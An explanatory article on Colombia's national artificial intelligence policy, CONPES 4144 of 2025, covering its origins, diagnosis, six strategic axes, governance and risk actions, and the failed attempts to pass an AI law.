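# Colombia's National Artificial Intelligence Policy (CONPES 4144 of 2025)

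## What the policy is and where it came from

CONPES 4144 is Colombia's national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Council for Economic and Social Policy, a group of cabinet ministers known by its Spanish initials, CONPES, approved it on 14 February 2025 under President Gustavo Petro. The numbered documents that the council approves are also called CONPES. *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) assigns ministries and other national bodies 106 actions to carry out by 2030, at an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos. It aims broadly to build the country's capacity to research, develop and adopt AI systems, and to use them ethically and sustainably, so that they help to change Colombia's society and economy. A 2019 document had treated AI as one part of a wider digital policy.

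### The council and the force of its documents

Colombia has had a council of this kind since 1958, and a 2015 law merged its economic and social branches. The council's current rules come from Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 1869 de 2017* (2017), which defines it as a collegiate body that advises the national government on economic and social development. All ministers and the director of the National Planning Department (DNP), the government's planning agency, can vote. Heads of other administrative departments can vote when the matter involves their functions. Members may not send delegates. The president chairs the sessions under Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 2148 de 2009* (2009). Later rules have replaced that decree's list of members.

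When the council approved CONPES 4144, seven of the nineteen ministries had acting ministers. These included the policy's two lead ministries, the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC) and the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias).

A CONPES document starts with a reasoned request from at least one council member. The DNP then coordinates the drafting with the bodies concerned, which are responsible for the accuracy of the information they supply. The DNP's director, who serves as the council's technical secretary, calls the session and circulates the text. Approval requires half the voting members plus one. Only the version the secretary publishes afterwards is definitive, and drafts do not bind the government. Each policy document must also include an Action and Monitoring Plan (PAS, by its Spanish initials), which lists every action with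 the body responsible, the indicative resources, the period and the variables for tracking it. The responsible bodies report on their progress twice a year.

A 2017 decree by the Presidencia de la República de Colombia gives the council the task of setting general orientations that the government's economic and social bodies must follow. The decree treats the actions in an approved document as commitments of the ministries and agencies that took them on, but it sets no penalty for a ministry that misses a deadline. It gives the council no power to impose obligations on companies. Because the decree addresses only state bodies, the policy appears not to bind companies. The content of CONPES 4144 supports this inference, since it offers private firms and universities a guide with recommendations. Their binding duties come from other laws, such as the 2012 data protection statute (Law 1581).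 New binding duties on AI would have to come from Congress, or from a regulator acting under an existing law. Members of Congress had filed at least seven AI bills in the 2023-2024 session alone, and CONPES took the bills' very different approaches as a sign that the country had not agreed on its priorities.

The policy has fairly weak control even over public spending. The council asks each body to prioritize the policy's actions within its sector's medium-term spending framework, but the document itself appropriates no money. The DNP can correct details through an addendum, but changing the objectives, scope, goals or recommendations requires a new document and a new vote. A later government, such as that of Abelardo de la Espriella, who succeeded Petro in August 2026, therefore cannot change the policy's aims by addendum, but it can replace the policy with a majority vote of its own council.

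### From CONPES 3975 to the 2024 roadmap

In May 2019 Colombia adopted the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, which sets out principles on human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The same year the council approved CONPES 3975, the national policy for digital transformation and artificial intelligence. It was the first Colombian policy to recognise AI as a technology that speeds up digital transformation. One part set out 21 actions to create favourable conditions for AI and the other technologies then grouped under the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The policy's term ended in 2022, and the council later said it had not covered models for governing AI.

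In March 2021 the government published an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence, with recommendations for the public sector and mechanisms for organisations to apply ethical principles. A 2022 decree repeated some of them. The council later found that the framework predated the surge in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and the like) and that Colombia had no tools to encourage, check or measure the framework's use. The second problem is more serious, because a new edition could fix the first.

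An expert mission ran from 2021 to 2022. Its ten international specialists focused on talent, work and sustainability. Their task was to tell policymakers where AI was heading and how Colombia might prepare. They worked on three projects: a platform for learning about AI, a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work, and a roadmap for using AI in ecologically sustainable development.

In February 2024, under the Petro government, MinCiencias launched a broader roadmap. It set out five "routes of innovation", including one for education and research and one for emerging industries. It also called for effective governance structures, ethics audits and a defined Colombian position in international bodies. Much of this reappeared a year later in CONPES 4144. None of the earlier documents (the framework, the mission and the roadmap) had the standing of a CONPES document. Colombia therefore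 went about two years without an AI policy at that level after CONPES 3975 expired.

All 106 actions in CONPES 4144 concern AI, compared with 21 in one part of CONPES 3975. The new policy also has separate parts for governance and risk, whereas its predecessor concentrated on enabling conditions. CONPES acknowledged that Colombia had never had a public policy specific to the dangers of AI, only general policies on digital security, intellectual property and gender equality that touched on some of them.

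### The draft of August 2024 and the consultation

The DNP published a draft on 6 August 2024 and set 15 August as the last day for comments. The same day, nine organisations and a professor at the Universidad de los Andes asked it to extend the period to 28 August. The organisations included digital rights, privacy and press freedom groups. They pointed out that government bodies had had more than seven months since the minister announced the project in January, while everyone else was getting little more than a week. One organisation, which had attended a consultation session in May, described it as a narrow exercise on implementation that left no room for its wider concerns.

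CONPES mentions neither this request nor a longer deadline in its account of the consultation. The council took six more months to approve the text, so extending the deadline by thirteen days would probably have done little harm.

That account reports more than 15 technical working groups, 150 representatives of different sectors and over 200 proposed actions. The participants came from public bodies, business, universities, multilateral organisations and civil society. These totals don't show how many of the proposals were included in the final 106 actions, or who had proposed them. A separate series of regional dialogues on AI drew 3,173 people, of whom 1,632 were academics.

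The policy's own diagnosis also cites the 2023 Latin American AI Index, which scored Colombia close to 0 out of 100 for involving society in making its AI strategy, compared with 100 for Chile and 75 for Argentina. The score predates CONPES 4144 and so reflects earlier efforts, but those are the efforts the signatories had in mind when they warned the government against repeating old mistakes.

CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the August draft, already had the six-part structure of the final text. People who commented on it could judge what the government wanted to do, but the draft had no chapters on monitoring, financing or recommendations.

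Some aims also changed between the draft and the approved policy. The draft's line of action on privacy was to monitor violations of people's rights through AI, while the approved one is to reduce them, which is much more demanding. The draft covered physical harm to people from AI systems, and the approved text adds mental harm. The line of action on foresight and strategic analysis no longer includes "international participation", although the approved diagnosis still lists it as a weakness.

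### The diagnosis

Pages 41 to 81 of the approved document describe existing problems, starting with three international rankings. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index compares countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index measures how prepared governments are to use AI. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence compiles the third, the Latin American AI Index. All scores are out of 100.

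| Index (2023) | Colombia's rank | Total | Highest component | Lowest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | 48 of 62 | 17.80 | Implementation, 46.26 | Research, development and innovation, 1.30 |
| Government AI Readiness Index | 53 of 193 | 57.85 | Governance, 74.98 | Technology sector, 35.28 |
| Latin American AI Index | 5 of 12 | 53.18 | Governance, 73.21 | Research, development and adoption, 35.04 |

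Governance was Colombia's strongest area in both of the indices that score it, yet the first of the six problems CONPES later identified was weak governance and the lack of any means of verifying ethical principles. CONPES explains that the good scores mostly reflect rules the country already had on data protection, cybersecurity and regulatory experiments. Colombia had no formal governance framework for AI itself. It ranked 48th of 138 countries in a 2024 index of responsible AI, which covers rights and ethics in more detail.

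The second problem is infrastructure and data. In 2023, 36.1% of households had no internet connection, fixed or mobile. The share was 63.1% among the poorest fifth and 7.4% among the richest. Public bodies also exchanged little data with one another. Only 111 national and local bodies were using X-Road, the state's data exchange platform.

Research, the third problem, was Colombia's weakest area in the rankings. Between 2019 and 2023 Colombia filed one AI patent application, while Mexico filed 86 and Brazil 305. The Colombian government invested 36.3 million dollars in AI in 2023, and the governments of Brazil and Argentina each invested more than 100 million.

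The fourth problem is a shortage of skills. A quarter of universities offered programmes specifically in AI, and 4.6% of young people and adults had advanced digital skills, according to UNESCO data from 2021.

The evidence for the fifth problem, the risks of AI, is weaker. CONPES cites a 433% rise in fraud incidents involving deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) in the first quarter of 2024. The figure comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, and CONPES gives no count of incidents, so the rise could be from a very small base. A PwC survey is perhaps more informative. It found that only 29% of the Colombian companies surveyed examined how their algorithms reach decisions.

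The sixth problem is low use of AI. Colombian businesses scored 11.2 for AI use in the 2023 regional index, against a Latin American average of 25.79. Colombia still ranked sixth of twelve countries on this measure, which suggests that a few leaders pull the average up. In the public sector, the researchers Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena found 113 automated decision systems in 2023, only some of which are AI systems.

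Most of these figures date from 2022 to 2024, so they are better read as a baseline for the policy than as a description of Colombia now. A few are also inconsistent. The share of people able to use a specialised programming language is given as 9.3% nationally, but 8.35% for men and 6.21% for women, and the national average cannot be higher than both. The share of public bodies that reported using AI in 2022 is printed as 23.82%, but 1,119 of the 5,034 surveyed is about 22%. Neither discrepancy changes the general picture, but anyone measuring progress against these numbers in 2030 will first have to go back to the original surveys.

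### The six axes

The council answered each problem with a "strategic axis", a part of the policy with its own objective, lines of action and estimated cost:

1. **Ethics and governance**: a governance model for AI, and ethical guidelines for public bodies.
2. **Data and infrastructure**: better connectivity, more computing capacity, and common standards for exchanging data.
3. **Research, development and innovation**: support for AI research and for moving its results into companies.
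4. **Skills and digital talent**: AI in schools and universities, and training for the wider population.
5. **Risk mitigation**: measures on digital security, jobs, privacy, intellectual property, inequality, the environment and harm to people.
6. **Use and adoption**: help for public bodies, firms and local governments, with projects in fields such as health, farming, energy and justice.

The DNP treats the first four objectives as enablers, the conditions a country needs before it can make much use of AI. The other two concern what happens once the systems are in use. Most of the objectives restate a problem from the diagnosis as a goal, so "low use and adoption" becomes "promote use and adoption". None of the six sets a numerical target. Business use of AI scored 11.2, for instance, but the sixth objective does not give a target score for 2030. The policy responds to some gaps in knowledge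 by asking for studies. CONPES reported that Colombia had no studies of AI's effect on intellectual property rights, and it asked the DNP to produce one by 2027.

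## Governance, ethics and protection from risks

Axis 1 covers how the state should oversee AI, and axis 5 covers the harm AI might do. Axis 1 has six actions, five of them due in 2025, the policy's first year. The policy assigns two of the six to the Administrative Department of the Presidency (Dapre), which supports the president.

| Action in axis 1 | Lead body | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Define a governance model, put it into practice, then formalise it in a legal instrument | Dapre | 2025 |
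| Create a National Advisory Council of AI Experts | MinCiencias | 2025 |
| Design and carry out a foresight strategy | DNP | 2025 |
| Write or adopt rules, ethical guidelines or codes of practice for national public bodies | Dapre | 2025 |
| Write a guide of recommendations for private organisations | MinCiencias | 2025 |
| Bring regional and local authorities into the evaluation and updating of the policy | DNP | 2028-2030 |

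### The governance model

CONPES 4144 leaves open who governs AI in Colombia. It required Dapre to design a "governance model" with MinTIC, MinCiencias and the DNP. The model must set out the bodies involved, their roles and the methods for evaluating the policy. Companies, universities, civil society, local governments and the other branches of the state must take part in both designing and running it. The evaluation must cover, among other things, the policy's ethical impact, its effect on fundamental rights and how well it represents the regions.

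Until then coordination had been informal. Dapre and the DNP led an inter-agency roundtable on AI, and MinCiencias ran its own groups around the 2024 roadmap. No legal text defined the remit of the roundtable or the groups, or their relation to older bodies such as the national digital security committee. The council did not say what kind of legal instrument should do so. A decree could probably divide responsibilities among ministries, but a new authority with power to fine companies would need a law.

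The expert council is to advise the government on research, guidelines, policies and projects. The action does not specify the council's size, who chooses its members or whether the government must respond to its advice. The DNP's foresight strategy is meant to track AI trends and spot problems early, since CONPES found that people in Colombia tended to react to AI with proposals that lacked a solid comparison with other countries' experience.

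Regional and local authorities get their own action only in 2028. The DNP has to work the ethical guidelines into local development plans, and the mayors and governors who take office in January 2028 will write new plans that year, which may explain the delay.

### Ethical rules and the Presidency's guide

Colombia had no means of checking whether anyone followed its ethical principles, so the line of action on ethics is meant to provide "mechanisms and capacities" for verification in the public and private sectors. Its three actions are the rules for public bodies, the recommendations for private organisations and the strategy for local authorities. None of them creates an auditor or a test, so verification would have to come from the governance model or from any provisions Dapre included in its rules.

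At least one of the 2025 products exists. Presidencia de la República's *Uso responsable de la IA* is an ethics guide for national public bodies that develop or use AI systems. The Presidency's digital transformation team wrote it, and MinTIC hosts it on its website. The guide is almost certainly the product of Dapre's action on ethical rules, because the team thanks MinTIC, MinCiencias, the DNP and the Communications Regulation Commission, the four bodies that the council had told Dapre to work with. The guide cites OECD work from 2025, so it dates from that year or later.

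The guide draws on principles from the OECD, the United Nations, UNESCO and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. UNESCO's principles, for example, rule out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and leave life-or-death decisions to people. The guide also describes the conditions a public body needs and the safeguards it should apply. An annex works through an AI system that ranks patients waiting for surgery, based on the experience of Britain's National Health Service.

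Before writing the guide, the government used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to identify the laws and rules Colombia needed to apply UNESCO's ethical principles. The assessment found an urgent need for new rules, including a revision of the 2012 data protection law and guidelines for classifying and supervising AI risks in each sector. The Presidencia de la República therefore describes its guide as a necessary step towards binding regulation. It also cites a 2024 assessment by the United Nations Development Programme, which gave Colombia 3.4 out of 5 for its readiness to use AI ethically and inclusively. That assessment found strengths in responsibility and inclusion, and gaps in technical skills, computing, equal access and coordination between institutions.

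### Protection from risks, harm by harm

Axis 5 has 21 actions: five studies or reports; seven guides, security models or guidelines; eight strategies or awareness activities; and one purchasing mechanism for digital security products. None gives an authority a new power to inspect, suspend or fine. Studies are a reasonable start where the country lacks data, and CONPES acknowledges lacking data on several of these harms. But a study reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, and the plan includes no follow-up action for most of these studies.

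The policy's most detailed plans are for **digital security**. In 2025, MinTIC had to update the government's information security model to cover threats from AI, and work with the defence ministry and the armed forces to define the minimum security capabilities organisations need. A version with recommendations for the private sector was due by 2026. Dapre's work on guidelines for safe AI use in public bodies, with training for managers and security officers, is scheduled for 2027 to 2030.

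By 2028, MinTIC must also publish standards for reporting AI security incidents. Each public body will then run its own system for monitoring them. The action does not extend to companies, and it covers only *digital security* incidents, although it appears under the heading of physical and mental harm. In one of the physical injuries that CONPES describes, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. People would not naturally report that as a breach of digital security, and axis 5 has no other action on physical harm.

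The policy acts latest on **false information**. CONPES calls the distortion of information through AI one of the most visible current problems, and cites OECD figures showing that only about 58% of Colombians could tell real information from erroneous information. Yet Dapre's public awareness campaign runs from 2028 to 2030, after the 2026 presidential election. MinTIC has an action due in 2026 to help public bodies identify verifiable information from AI systems, but it does not address the public.

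On job loss, the council relied on an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI could expose 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean to replacement. The estimate does not forecast how many people will lose work. The labour ministry had until 2026 to study how digital change affects particular occupations. Its strategy to protect workers through retraining and information about their rights runs until 2030. Because the two actions overlap, the ministry could start designing protection before it knows which occupations need it most.

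**Privacy** is the responsibility of the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection, consumer and competition law. In 2025 it had to compare other countries' practices and recommend ways to keep Colombian data protection law up to date. From 2026 to 2030 it must publish a yearly report on AI's possible harm to privacy, based on the security incidents recorded in its national register of databases. Such a report would include a leak of customer records, but probably not a lender's use of lawfully held data to profile and reject an applicant, which isn't a security incident.

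The 2012 data protection law has a deeper problem. CONPES 4144 notes that the law assumes people take an active part in how others use their data, when many have little information or control. If an AI system processes data without human intervention, it may be unclear who gave permission and who is responsible. The approved line of action aims to reduce privacy violations, but its comparative study and annual report only monitor them.

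The DNP's study on **intellectual property** is due in 2027, and the DNP has until 2030 to set up regular measurement of AI's effects through the existing intellectual property commission. The measurement starts alongside the study, although the study is meant to establish what needs measuring. The trade ministry must strengthen the institutions that protect these rights by 2027, and the culture ministry is preparing a strategy for film, sound and other media that also covers bias and accessibility.

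**Gender-based violence** includes sexual deepfakes. About 95% of deepfakes online are sexual content made without consent, according to a figure the council cites from Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. In response, the Communications Regulation Commission is due to produce an information and prevention strategy by 2027 for civil society and the authorities that protect citizens' rights. This might help officials recognise a case when a victim brings one, but it does not give victims a faster way to have an image removed. A separate action by the interior ministry, also due by 2027, aims to prevent AI from violating the rights of ethnic groups, LGBTIQ+ people and historically excluded groups.

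The environment ministry had until 2026 to write technical guidelines on AI's energy use. The policy's diagnosis also discusses electronic waste and the water that data centres use for cooling, but this action does not mention either. Colombia had no figures for the resources that AI uses because its environmental accounts did not separate AI from other activities.

The health ministry must review reliable scientific studies on mental health by 2027 and propose ways to prevent or reduce harm. Neither the 2013 mental health law nor the national mental health policy examines the effects of technology, and Colombia has no statistics on these effects. A literature review cannot supply those statistics because the missing data are about Colombians.

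### Frontier models and loss of control

The policy includes no actions to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) or to prepare for people losing control of an AI system. Its diagnosis of risks does not discuss frontier models and mentions "loss of control" only once, in reference to an autonomous vehicle. The policy cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of more than 700 risks, but only as evidence of harm to physical and mental health.

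One possible explanation is that Colombia mostly uses models that others build. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026) collected comments on the government's later AI bill and sent them to Congress. The Universidad de los Andes and the Universidad Externado de Colombia have run this forum of officials, companies, civil society groups, unions and academics since 2023. A digital transformation unit that took part observed that nobody in Colombia develops foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built, and that organisations connect to foreign ones, adapt them and use them.

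Colombia therefore has little influence over how developers train these models, but it could still require tests before a hospital or court relies on one. According to another participant, the bill would have done little to close the gap because it set no duties for general-purpose models and did not specifically require testing high-risk systems by attacking them.

### The attempts to pass a law

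The policy does not bind companies, so new duties that carry penalties need a basis in law. Some may need a *statutory law*, a special type that the Constitution reserves for matters such as fundamental rights. Congress must pass it by an absolute majority, and the Constitutional Court reviews it before it takes effect. One contributor to the forum argued that the government's bill needed this procedure wherever it substantially changed how personal data is handled.

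MinCiencias and MinTIC filed that bill in 2025. It was Senate Bill 043, joined with House Bill 324. It sorted AI systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does:

- It banned critical-risk systems for general use, with an exception for scientific research.
- It required an impact assessment for high-risk systems.
- It set lighter transparency duties for some other systems and encouraged voluntary codes for minimal-risk ones.

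The maximum fine was 3,000 monthly minimum wages, which one participant in the forum thought too low to deter large companies.

The bill received a favourable committee report, with amendments. Lozano's *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* (2026) reports that it failed on 19 June 2026 without a debate or a vote, even though President Petro had asked Congress to treat it as urgent. In Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), the lawyer Sergio Michelsen explained that Congress had shelved the bill, not suspended it, so any new attempt must restart from the first debate.

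A new attempt, Bill 025 of 2026, soon followed. Adolfo Gómez, another lawyer who spoke to Semana, said it largely repeats the old text, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. In early October 2026, Lozano counted two new AI bills pending in Congress, one filed in the House in July and one by Senator John Amaya Rodríguez.

Lozano wants binding rules because AI is already replacing workers such as designers and copy editors, helping governments track migrants and inflating the image of politicians during campaigns. He also complains that the two new bills focus on risk and algorithmic discrimination without starting from a serious study of who will lose their jobs. The labour ministry was supposed to produce a similar study under axis 5 by the end of 2026.

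The technology industry's trade association asked Congress to shelve the 2025 bill. According to Lozano, the association argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a partner at the law firm Serrano Martínez, told Semana that he expected the De la Espriella government not to support the refiled bill as it stands, because such regulation could harm the sector.

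The 2.4% figure may not reflect use in 2026, because CONPES gives the same share for small and medium-sized firms and takes it from a 2020 document. Low use is also a poor argument against a law aimed at dangerous systems, since most small firms would have few duties under it. But the bill's principles called for impact assessments of *all* AI systems, as Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes who helps to run the forum, pointed out. He proposed limiting the duty to high-risk systems, which would address much of the industry's worry about small firms.

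The forum's working group on risk took a similar middle position. It wanted a clear list of banned practices and a risk management system adapted to Colombia, and it warned against copying the European model. It cited the country's anti-money-laundering systems as a cautionary example because they work, but their complexity puts a disproportionate burden on those who must comply. The group could not agree on whether risk management should be compulsory from the start.

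Asobancaria, the banks' trade association, raised more technical objections. It noted that the bill required a new impact assessment after a "substantial modification" of a system without defining that term. It also asked who would pay if a company followed an approved plan in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial of a new product) and still harmed somebody. Both look like drafting problems that Congress could fix without abandoning the bill.

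### Who should be in charge

The bill drew its sharpest criticism for making MinCiencias the National AI Authority. Participants in several of the forum's working groups agreed that this was a mistake, because a ministry whose job is to promote AI research would also have to restrain it. They said this would make the ministry *juez y parte* (judge and party in the same case). They added that MinCiencias lacked the specialist staff, laboratories and budget for the role, and that a change of government could interrupt the work.

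Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor also reports the objection that the bill did not match CONPES 4144. The council had asked for a participatory governance model, but the bill made one ministry responsible for coordination. The agenda of Mesa Multiactor Inteligencia Artificial's *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025) shows that the forum had devoted its ninth session, in May 2025, to the policy's governance, with a DNP official among the opening speakers. Participants stressed then that no single institution could lead AI governance. The mismatch is harder to excuse because both ministries that filed the bill were supposed to be helping Dapre design the governance model that same year.

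These views are limited evidence. The session on the bill, held on 29 October 2025, had 135 people connected at the start and 35 at the end, so "consensus" means agreement among a fairly small group who chose to attend. They were also discussing the original text, before the committee amended it.

The bill would have created an expert council by law, but the governance group doubted that Colombia needed one, because existing commissions on science, competitiveness and innovation already give this kind of advice. The group was debating this two months before CONPES 4144's deadline for creating the council. Asobancaria feared that the council, an intersectoral committee and a separate sandbox committee would duplicate one another's work.

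The governance group suggested that an existing body such as the SIC could check compliance and impose penalties, since it already has experience with data protection and competition. A specialised agency would monitor the technology. Contributors from the judiciary argued that an executive body could weaken judicial independence if it set rules or audits for AI in the courts.

Proposals for the new agency ranged from one attached to MinCiencias, with its own budget and technical autonomy, to one independent of any ministry that would cover all three branches of the state. Attaching it to MinCiencias would be simpler but would leave some of the conflict of interest. One professor estimated that an agency would cost 14,000 million pesos a year to run. Over the policy's six years, that would total 84,000 million, more than a sixth of the estimated cost of all 106 actions.

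## Infrastructure, research, skills and adoption

The four remaining axes contain 79 of the policy's 106 actions. Axis 2 should supply internet connections, computing power and data. Under axis 3, universities and companies would use these for research. Under axis 4, schools and training centres would prepare people to build and operate AI systems. Axis 6 then brings these systems into use in public bodies, businesses and regions.

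CONPES did not make any sector project wait for the infrastructure it needs, which may save time. Of the 26 sector projects in axis 6, 22 were scheduled to start in 2025, when most of the work on data and computing was also just beginning. The health ministry, for example, has until 2028 to build AI tools for analysing health data. The national statistics office, DANE, has until the same year to make public data more representative of different population groups, so the ministry could finish its tools before it has suitable data to train them on.

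The council set the dates below in February 2025. A passed deadline does not show whether the responsible body did the work.

### Connectivity

Six of the ten actions on connectivity concern radio spectrum, the frequencies that the state licenses to phone companies and other users. By 2027 MinTIC must set technical conditions, fees and licensing procedures for private wireless networks and connected devices in places such as factories, hospitals and farms. By the same year it must also set rules for affordable wireless broadband in rural and remote areas, including satellite services, with fees low enough to keep prices down. The National Spectrum Agency had until 2026 to study how much spectrum AI applications need, and has until 2027 to model future demand in each part of the country, in preparation for 6G mobile networks.

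The most practical of the six, due from MinTIC in 2025, would let telecommunications companies pay some of their spectrum fees by providing or improving internet access instead of in cash. Unlike a study or technical standard, it could directly connect villages to the internet.

The other four actions address practical obstacles. The Communications Regulation Commission had until 2026 to publish a guide to the permits for building networks in ecologically important areas, and to promote infrastructure sharing between telecommunications and other sectors. MinTIC also had until 2026 to put its guides and model projects on local governments' websites. The DNP was to design an official measure of digital poverty in 2025, with a first measurement in 2026.

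Very little of this is specific to AI, but a family without a connection gains nothing from an AI service that runs on one.

### Computing

Computing has four actions, which three different bodies lead:

| Action | Lead body | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the public sector's computing needs, then plan and co-finance improvements | Dapre | 2025-2027 |
| Design and carry out a national strategy for AI and big data computing | MinTIC | 2025-2030 |
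| Design and carry out a strategy for regional and national data and computing centres | MinTIC | 2025-2027 |
| Create an instrument that enables or speeds up hyperscale data centres | MinCiencias | 2025-2026 |

The national strategy should give Colombia the capacity to run large AI models. The regional centres would host data and AI projects and train people locally. Each centre needs a building, equipment, staff and long-term funding, and MinTIC has to plan for the centres' energy and water use.

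CONPES wanted hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that cloud companies and AI developers use, to run on renewable energy and use little water. It did not specify the "instrument" for achieving this, which could be a tax incentive, a fund or a set of rules. It gave the job to MinCiencias alone, but a research ministry does not control the electricity supply or the telecommunications network. For the much smaller regional centres, however, MinTIC has to work with the energy ministry.

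The plans also overlap. Under axis 6, the energy ministry must write a computing strategy for mining and energy by 2028, in an action worded almost the same as the national one. Two strategies for the same kind of equipment could easily lead to duplicate purchases, though large sectors may well have special needs. Dapre's assessment of what public bodies need, which runs until 2027, would be the obvious way to prevent duplication.

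In early December 2026, MinCiencias had until the end of the month for the centres, and MinTIC had another year for the hyperscale instrument. The outcome of both remains unconfirmed.

### Data

The remaining 16 actions in axis 2 concern data, and MinTIC leads most of them. In 2025 it was to publish a strategy for open data, meaning public data that anyone may reuse. By 2026 it had to set standards for interoperability, the ability of different bodies' computer systems to exchange data, and find a more reliable way to run the state's data exchange service. It must also update the national data infrastructure plan by 2030.

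MinTIC's guide to synthetic data was due in 2025. Synthetic data are artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of real ones. A hospital could use them to let a developer test a system without handing over patients' files. However, synthetic data can reproduce the gaps and biases of the original records.

The most ambitious action belongs to Dapre, which had until 2026 to design and set up a *data trust*. In a data trust, a trusted body manages data under agreed rules on behalf of the people or organisations it comes from. The Colombian version is meant to make personal data portable, so that people could, for example, take their payment history from one bank to another. It would include technical infrastructure, applications for users and rules for governing the data, and companies could build AI products on it. CONPES did not decide who would run the trust or be responsible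 for a leak. Those decisions matter more than the software, because people have little reason to move their data into a system if they don't know who manages it.

The DNP had to set up a data analytics network for the public sector in 2025, in alliance with existing networks elsewhere in the country. Its data analytics network, Renadia, could plausibly be the one required, but this is not confirmed. To meet the requirement, Renadia would have to connect analysts in public bodies with those outside networks and let them share resources; a website or a series of events would not be enough.

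The evidence is firmer for a smaller product, a guide to help local governments prepare investment projects in data infrastructure. The DNP had until 2026 to write it. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary version from July 2025, so the DNP had at least started within five months of the policy's approval.

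### Research and innovation

Axis 3 has only six actions, and MinCiencias leads four of them. The main source of money is a joint call, in which several funders pool resources and choose projects together. Universities, research centres and companies could lead projects, and the call was meant to take regional needs into account. MinCiencias had until 2026 to set up the call with the finance ministry, the DNP and iNNpulsa, the government's business growth agency. The council did not fix the size of the fund or the number of projects.

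MinCiencias also has until 2029 to promote regional hubs for AI research, where companies, universities, civil society and public bodies would work together. The defence ministry and the national training service, SENA, are its partners. A separate strategy, due in 2025, was to transfer AI research results to companies.

Colombia gives tax benefits to approved research and development projects under criteria set by a national council. The policy's tax measure required MinCiencias to propose in 2025 that the council give priority to AI projects until the policy ends. Companies that adopt AI to improve their production could qualify, as could those that develop it. The measure creates no new tax benefit, and it counts as complete once MinCiencias submits the proposal, whether or not the council accepts it.

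The defence ministry had until 2026 to draw up a strategy for AI research in security and defence, and the sports ministry has until 2030 to do the same for sport and physical activity. The sport strategy is one of the policy's six research actions, which is an odd choice given how little AI research Colombia does.

### Skills, from schools to SENA

Until 2030, Computadores para Educar, the state programme that supplies schools with computers, must target its deliveries so that devices arrive with teaching materials and match the expansion of school internet access. The education ministry also has until 2030 to build ethical and educational uses of AI into teaching and to improve the digital skills of students and teachers. It had until 2026 to add a section on AI to its document on the safe use of technology and to recommend ways of assessing digital skills in the Saber national school examinations.

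MinTIC leads a separate "mission" on digital technology in education, which will recommend how to bring AI into the school system. The mission also runs until 2030, so the education ministry will be changing its teaching while MinTIC is still working out what to recommend. Most students who were in their last two years of school in 2025 will have left before either ministry finishes this work.

Between 2025 and 2030, SENA must update its AI courses for adults to fit what employers need. The labour ministry has until 2027 to identify the qualifications businesses are looking for, and SENA will use other information until the ministry's system for this is available. MinTIC will run AI literacy programmes for the general population until 2030.

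The labour ministry is also responsible for recognition of prior learning, which gives people formal credit for skills they acquired at work or on their own. It has until 2030 to create a way to recognise digital and AI skills. This could help self-taught programmers without a degree, and it costs far less than sending them back to class.

The education ministry has until 2027 to carry out an awareness strategy encouraging universities to include ethics in AI-related degrees, but universities can ignore it. DANE has until 2028 to add questions on public understanding of AI to its surveys where technically feasible. None of the 14 actions in axis 4 specifies how many teachers or workers to train, so completing them all would not show whether the skills shortage had shrunk.

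### Adoption in government, business and the regions

Axis 6 has two actions for public bodies in general, one for companies, and 26 sector projects. Besides the procurement guidelines, MinTIC must offer public bodies technical support from 2026 to 2030 to help them look for uses of AI and test prototypes.

The DNP leads the only action for companies, which runs until 2030. It has to choose measures such as technical support, information and training, and fit them into existing business programmes. In a 2022 IBM survey cited in CONPES 4144, the main barriers to adoption in Colombia were limited knowledge of AI (26%), a lack of tools for developing models (24%) and high prices (21%). Training could help with the first barrier, but the other two need money or shared equipment, which a small firm would have to seek through the research call or a regional computing centre.

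The sector projects range from farming to museums. Some would produce a working system and others only a plan or an evaluation:

| Field | Project | Lead body | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Add AI to El Campo Innova, a platform for agricultural advisers | Agriculture ministry | 2025-2030 |
| Environment | Use AI in environmental monitoring systems | Environment ministry | 2026-2030 |
| Transport | Predict damage to transport infrastructure and prepare contingency plans | Transport ministry | 2025-2030 |
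| Water | Simulate land use and demand for drinking water | Housing ministry | 2025-2028 |
| Land registry | Evaluate whether an AI system would be useful | Agustín Codazzi Geographic Institute | 2025-2029 |
| Libraries | Plan and introduce AI in the National Library and public libraries | Culture ministry | 2025-2030 |

The justice ministry has until 2028 to design an AI system for LegalAPP, its legal guidance tool. A user would describe a problem, and the system would explain which procedures apply and, where possible, provide a "product" for solving it, presumably something like a draft petition. The council cited an index for 2022 in which Colombian courts resolved only 42 of every 100 cases before them, so a tool that settles simple matters earlier could be valuable. It could also do harm if it sent someone to the wrong authority and a deadline passed. The action requires the ministry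 to design and present the system, but doesn't explicitly require it to put the system into service.

By 2029 the energy ministry must build an information system that uses AI to monitor **wholesale electricity prices**, including the spot price, and power dispatch (the selection of plants that will run). Its partners include the energy regulator and the mining and energy planning unit. Timely information could help the authorities notice an unusual price rise while it is happening, though they would still need to work out whether drought, high demand or a generator's behaviour had caused it.

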